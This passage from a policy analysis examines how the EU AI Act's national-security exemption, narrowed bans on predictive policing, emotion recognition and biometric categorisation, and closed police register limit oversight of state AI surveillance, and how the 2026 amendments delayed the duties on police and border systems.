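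According to the Act's preamble, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 24*, the exemption applies whether a public or private entity carries out the activity. A company that builds software only for an intelligence service therefore has no obligations under the Act, including risk management and registration. Without the exemption, regulators could inspect the company's files and learn what the service can do.

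An intelligence service might buy face-matching software from such a company to follow foreign spies, and later lend it to police who are looking for a gang of armed robbers. Under Recital 24, the Act applies once anyone uses the system for law enforcement, even temporarily, and the new user must make sure that the system complies. The police would have to meet all the Act's conditions for live recognition before using the software in the street. They might also find that the company never tested or documented it as the Act requires, which is hard to fix afterwards.

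If the company had sold the product for both spying and policing, it would have had to comply with the Act from the start. The intelligence service could still have used the product without its limits, because the end of the recital, which the German consultancy DATUREX reproduces, exempts the use of police systems for national security.

It is harder to tell whether the exemption applies if the service keeps the software and gives the police only a name. If the service ran the search to catch the robbers, it was doing police work and the exemption should not apply. If it came across a robber while looking for spies, the search was exempt, and other laws govern what the police may do with the tip. An outsider would struggle to tell these two cases apart.

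### Can a government escape the Act by invoking national security?

Critics say a government can avoid the Act's limits on police by invoking national security, because the Act doesn't define the term and the government is the first to decide what counts. Terrorism is the clearest example. Police who use live recognition against a terrorist threat must follow Article 5, but if the government describes the same search as a national-security operation, it can claim that those rules don't apply. Journalists quoted by Statewatch warned that police could use the exemption to put climate demonstrations under AI surveillance.

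Tech Policy Press' *When National Security Becomes a Shield for Evading AI Accountability* notes that Hungary's government had not invoked the national-security exemption to justify facial recognition at banned Pride events, but argues that it easily could. Three civil-liberties groups, including the Hungarian Civil Liberties Union, have urged the Commission to take legal action against Hungary for breaching the Act.

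Defenders of the exemption usually reply that the EU had no choice, because Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union makes national security the sole responsibility of each member state. They argue that the exemption only repeats a limit that would exist anyway, and that a law on which software intelligence services must use would exceed the EU's powers.

Several governments made the same argument to the EU Court of Justice in a group of cases about telephone and internet records, including one brought by La Quadrature du Net, a French digital rights group. The governments said EU privacy law could not apply to national rules that made telecom companies keep customers' data, or hand it to intelligence agencies, for national security. The Court disagreed. According to its *Press Release No 123/20* (2020), such rules fall under the EU's directive on electronic privacy because they require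 companies to process data. The Court added that a national-security purpose alone does not free a member state from EU law.

The treaties may stop the EU from running intelligence services, but the ruling suggests that they did not require it to exempt private suppliers, so the reply is overstated. According to Statewatch, the academic Plixavra Vogiatzoglou goes further and argues that the exemption conflicts with the Court's case law.

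The ruling also falls short of what the critics want. The privacy directive expressly allowed governments to restrict its protections for national security under certain conditions, and the Court inferred from this that such measures fell within the directive's scope. The AI Act excludes national-security uses outright, including those by private entities. It is hard to see how a court could apply the Act's duties to a use that lawmakers deliberately excluded. The judgment also held that national law governs measures that states carry out themselves without placing duties on companies, although those states must still respect the European Convention on Human Rights.

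The Court can decide whether a government's use of the exemption falls within national security. In the same judgment, it described national security as protecting the essential functions of the state against activities, such as terrorism, that could seriously destabilise a country. It treated this as a weightier aim than fighting crime or keeping public order. A Pride march or a blocked motorway would not meet that description, and a government that relied on the exemption in either case ought to lose.

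The Court let governments facing a serious threat that is "genuine and present or foreseeable" order companies to keep everyone's communications data. Even then, the order must last no longer than strictly necessary, and a court or independent body must be able to review it. Those conditions concern telecom data, but a judge could apply them in a dispute over AI surveillance under data-protection law.

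A government that wrongly invokes national security may well lose in court, but only if somebody finds out about the system and brings a case. This practical problem is the critics' strongest point, and the written question that Bricmont co-signed in November 2024 addressed it.

### What France asked for

In January 2025 the French investigative outlet Disclose reported that France had worked privately to make the Act allow more police surveillance. According to a summary of its findings in a document from the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of the French parliament, France wanted to be able to use live biometric recognition in public whenever it judged that national security was at stake, and it considered maintaining public order part of national security. Disclose traced the effort to a closed meeting with other European governments on 18 November 2022, less than three weeks before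 they agreed on their position.

The left-wing deputy Ugo Bernalicis raised the findings with the French government in a parliamentary question, recorded in the Assemblée nationale's *Directive européenne sur l'intelligence artificielle*. If France did count public order as national security, it interpreted the term far more broadly than the Court did.

Investigate Europe's *France spearheads member state campaign to dilute European AI regulation*, published on 22 January 2025, also used internal documents from the negotiations and found that other governments had joined in. The reporters reviewed more than 100 documents, according to Biometric Update's *All eyes on AI Act exemptions*. France and others wanted to let police and border authorities use emotion recognition. Greece wanted live biometric analysis of citizens, refugees and asylum seekers in public spaces.

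Some of this appeared in proposals that France circulated while it chaired the Council in 2022. Statewatch's *Plans to loosen controls on law enforcement use of artificial intelligence* reported at the time that the proposals would make biometric surveillance easier and cut the transparency duties on police.

La Quadrature du Net's *In France, the eternal return of facial recognition* accuses the French government of playing a double game. The sports minister had assured the French parliament that a surveillance system then under debate involved no biometric identification, while French negotiators in Brussels pressed for police exemptions. The two are compatible, since a government can keep a power available in EU law without using it in a particular national law. But French voters would have had a better debate if they had known about both positions.

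The documents are good evidence of what governments wanted, much of which ended up in the final text. They are weaker evidence that France alone was responsible, because many governments wanted similar things.

### Three bans that became narrower

Governments also resisted the Parliament's bans on predictive policing, emotion recognition and biometric categorisation (sorting people into groups by their faces or other bodily traits). The Commission's 2021 proposal had banned none of the three. The Parliament added broad bans in June 2023, which negotiators later narrowed.

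| Practice | Parliament's text, June 2023 | Final Act | A police or border use the Act still allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive policing | Banned predicting criminal or administrative offences by profiling people or groups, including by their location or past crimes | Bans predicting that someone will commit a crime if the prediction is based solely on profiling or personality traits | Ranking neighbourhoods by expected burglaries |
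| Emotion recognition | Banned in policing, border management, workplaces and education | Banned in workplaces and education, except for medical or safety reasons | Judging whether a traveller seems nervous in a border interview |
| Biometric categorisation | Banned sorting people by sensitive or protected characteristics, except for approved therapy with consent | Bans using biometric data to infer race, political opinions, trade union membership, religion or beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation, with an exception that mentions law enforcement | Sorting lawfully obtained photographs by hair colour |

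The ban on predictive policing is narrow mainly because it covers only risk assessments based "solely" on profiling or personality traits. Police may still use profiling software to support a human assessment if objective facts already link the person to a crime. According to Statewatch, police can't run the software over a large dataset to single people out, but they can use it on someone they have already singled out.

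The Commission's February 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices confirm that the ban generally does not cover predictions about places, because these do not assess an individual. But the ban can apply if police use a neighbourhood's score to rate the people who live there. The guidelines also exclude administrative offences from the ban, an exclusion that the European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's privacy watchdog, had found unconvincing. The ban does not cover immigration decisions either, so ETIAS, the EU's planned travel-authorisation system, can use algorithms to assess whether a visitor poses a security or illegal-immigration risk.

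The negotiators removed policing and borders from the list of places where the Parliament wanted to ban emotion recognition. Under the guidelines, the remaining ban protects workers, including job applicants, but a call centre may still analyse its customers' emotions. By the same logic, a border force may monitor travellers' emotions but not those of its own guards. The data protection supervisor objected that the reason for the ban, an imbalance of power, applies even more strongly to police and border checks. This objection is hard to answer, because an asylum seeker can't walk away from an interview the way an employee can sometimes leave a job.

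The exception to the categorisation ban is badly drafted. It covers the labelling or filtering of lawfully acquired biometric datasets "or categorizing of biometric data in the area of law enforcement". Police could read this as permission to sort people by any characteristic, including religion. Statewatch thinks the Spanish version supports that broad reading. Investigate Europe warned that police could use the technology on people because of their suspected politics or beliefs.

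The data protection supervisor reads the exception narrowly, as a reminder that other kinds of categorisation are legitimate. The guidelines give the harmless example of labelling data to check that a dataset represents all demographic groups fairly. The narrow reading makes more sense, because the broad one would let police do almost everything the ban forbids. But the guidelines don't bind the courts, and the Court of Justice would make the final decision.

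According to Statewatch, Ireland has opted out of the police provisions in the bans on individual risk assessment and biometric categorisation, though its police must still follow data-protection law.

### The register the public cannot read

The uses that were not banned are mostly high-risk, so authorities must register them in the EU database. The public can search most of the database to see what authorities use and why, but police systems are in a closed part that only the Commission and the supervisory authorities can see. Under Article 49(4), set out in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 49*, systems for migration, asylum and border control also go into the closed part. National-security systems do not have to be registered at all.

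Statewatch accepts that police may need to keep details of an investigation secret, but argues that the methods available to them should be public so that voters and elected members can debate them. Secrecy also makes it harder for defendants to defend themselves, because they can't challenge the accuracy of a face-matching system if they don't know it picked them out. Police in the United States have obscured their use of facial recognition in this way.

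The operational argument for secrecy is that criminals could use the register too. A smuggling gang that knew which software a border post ran could choose another crossing or practise defeating that software. Police chiefs lobbied for exceptions. In a document obtained by Statewatch, the European Clearing Board, a police body, took credit for changing the governments' position on listing police systems publicly. The board may have exaggerated its influence, but it clearly wanted the change.

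This argument justifies hiding locations and technical settings. It is a much weaker reason to hide that a police force uses facial recognition, or for what purpose. It also doesn't explain why the closed section contains less information than the public one. The European Commission's *Annex 8* allows police and migration systems to be registered without instructions for use or a description of their input data and how they work. Criminals can't read the closed section anyway, so these omissions withhold information from regulators, who have to request it separately.

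### What the 2026 law changed

On 19 November 2025, the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed amendments to the Act. The European Parliament (2026) approved the negotiated version on 16 June 2026, and it took effect on 27 July. The new law leaves Article 2(3) and the three narrowed bans unchanged.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) affects policing mainly by delaying the duties for high-risk uses of AI, such as policing, migration control and hiring. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 and will now start on 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, the regulation moves the date from August 2027 to August 2028.

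Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to make police systems already in use before December 2027 comply with the Act, unless they significantly change a system's design sooner. The EU's large border and police databases, including Eurodac, on which Bricmont negotiated, must comply by the end of 2030 if they were running by August 2027.

The delay matters most for the practices that the negotiators removed from the Parliament's list of bans. Until the high-risk duties start, a border force that uses emotion recognition is subject to neither a ban nor those duties, although data-protection law still applies.

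The European Commission argues in its *Explanatory Memorandum* that simpler rules would make Europe more competitive while keeping its standards high. The preamble to the new law gives more specific reasons: the technical standards for how companies should comply were late, as were the national authorities meant to supervise them, and starting on time would have raised costs considerably.

This argument is fair for a company that has to prove its software is accurate and doesn't yet know which test to use, but it doesn't work well for some of the duties on the police. Officers don't need a technical standard to ask a court or an administrative authority to approve a search of recorded footage, but the new law delayed that duty along with the rest.

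The law also adds a ban that was not in the Commission's proposal. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has prohibited AI that makes realistic intimate images, video or audio of identifiable people without their explicit consent, along with AI that makes child sexual abuse material. The ban covers "nudifier" apps designed for this purpose, as well as general image generators if they can readily produce such material and their makers have not taken reasonable precautions. Users break the ban only if they make the material on purpose. Police may still generate child abuse material for an investigation where national law allows it.

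In Greens/EFA's *Nudifier ban*, Van Sparrentak said the group had turned an attempt to weaken the rules into "a Green win especially for women and children" and had kept deregulation to a minimum. Markéta Gregorová, one of the Pirates who voted against the Act in 2024, negotiated the changes for the group on the civil liberties committee. She said she was proud of the new ban. Neither mentioned the extra 16 months for police and migration systems.
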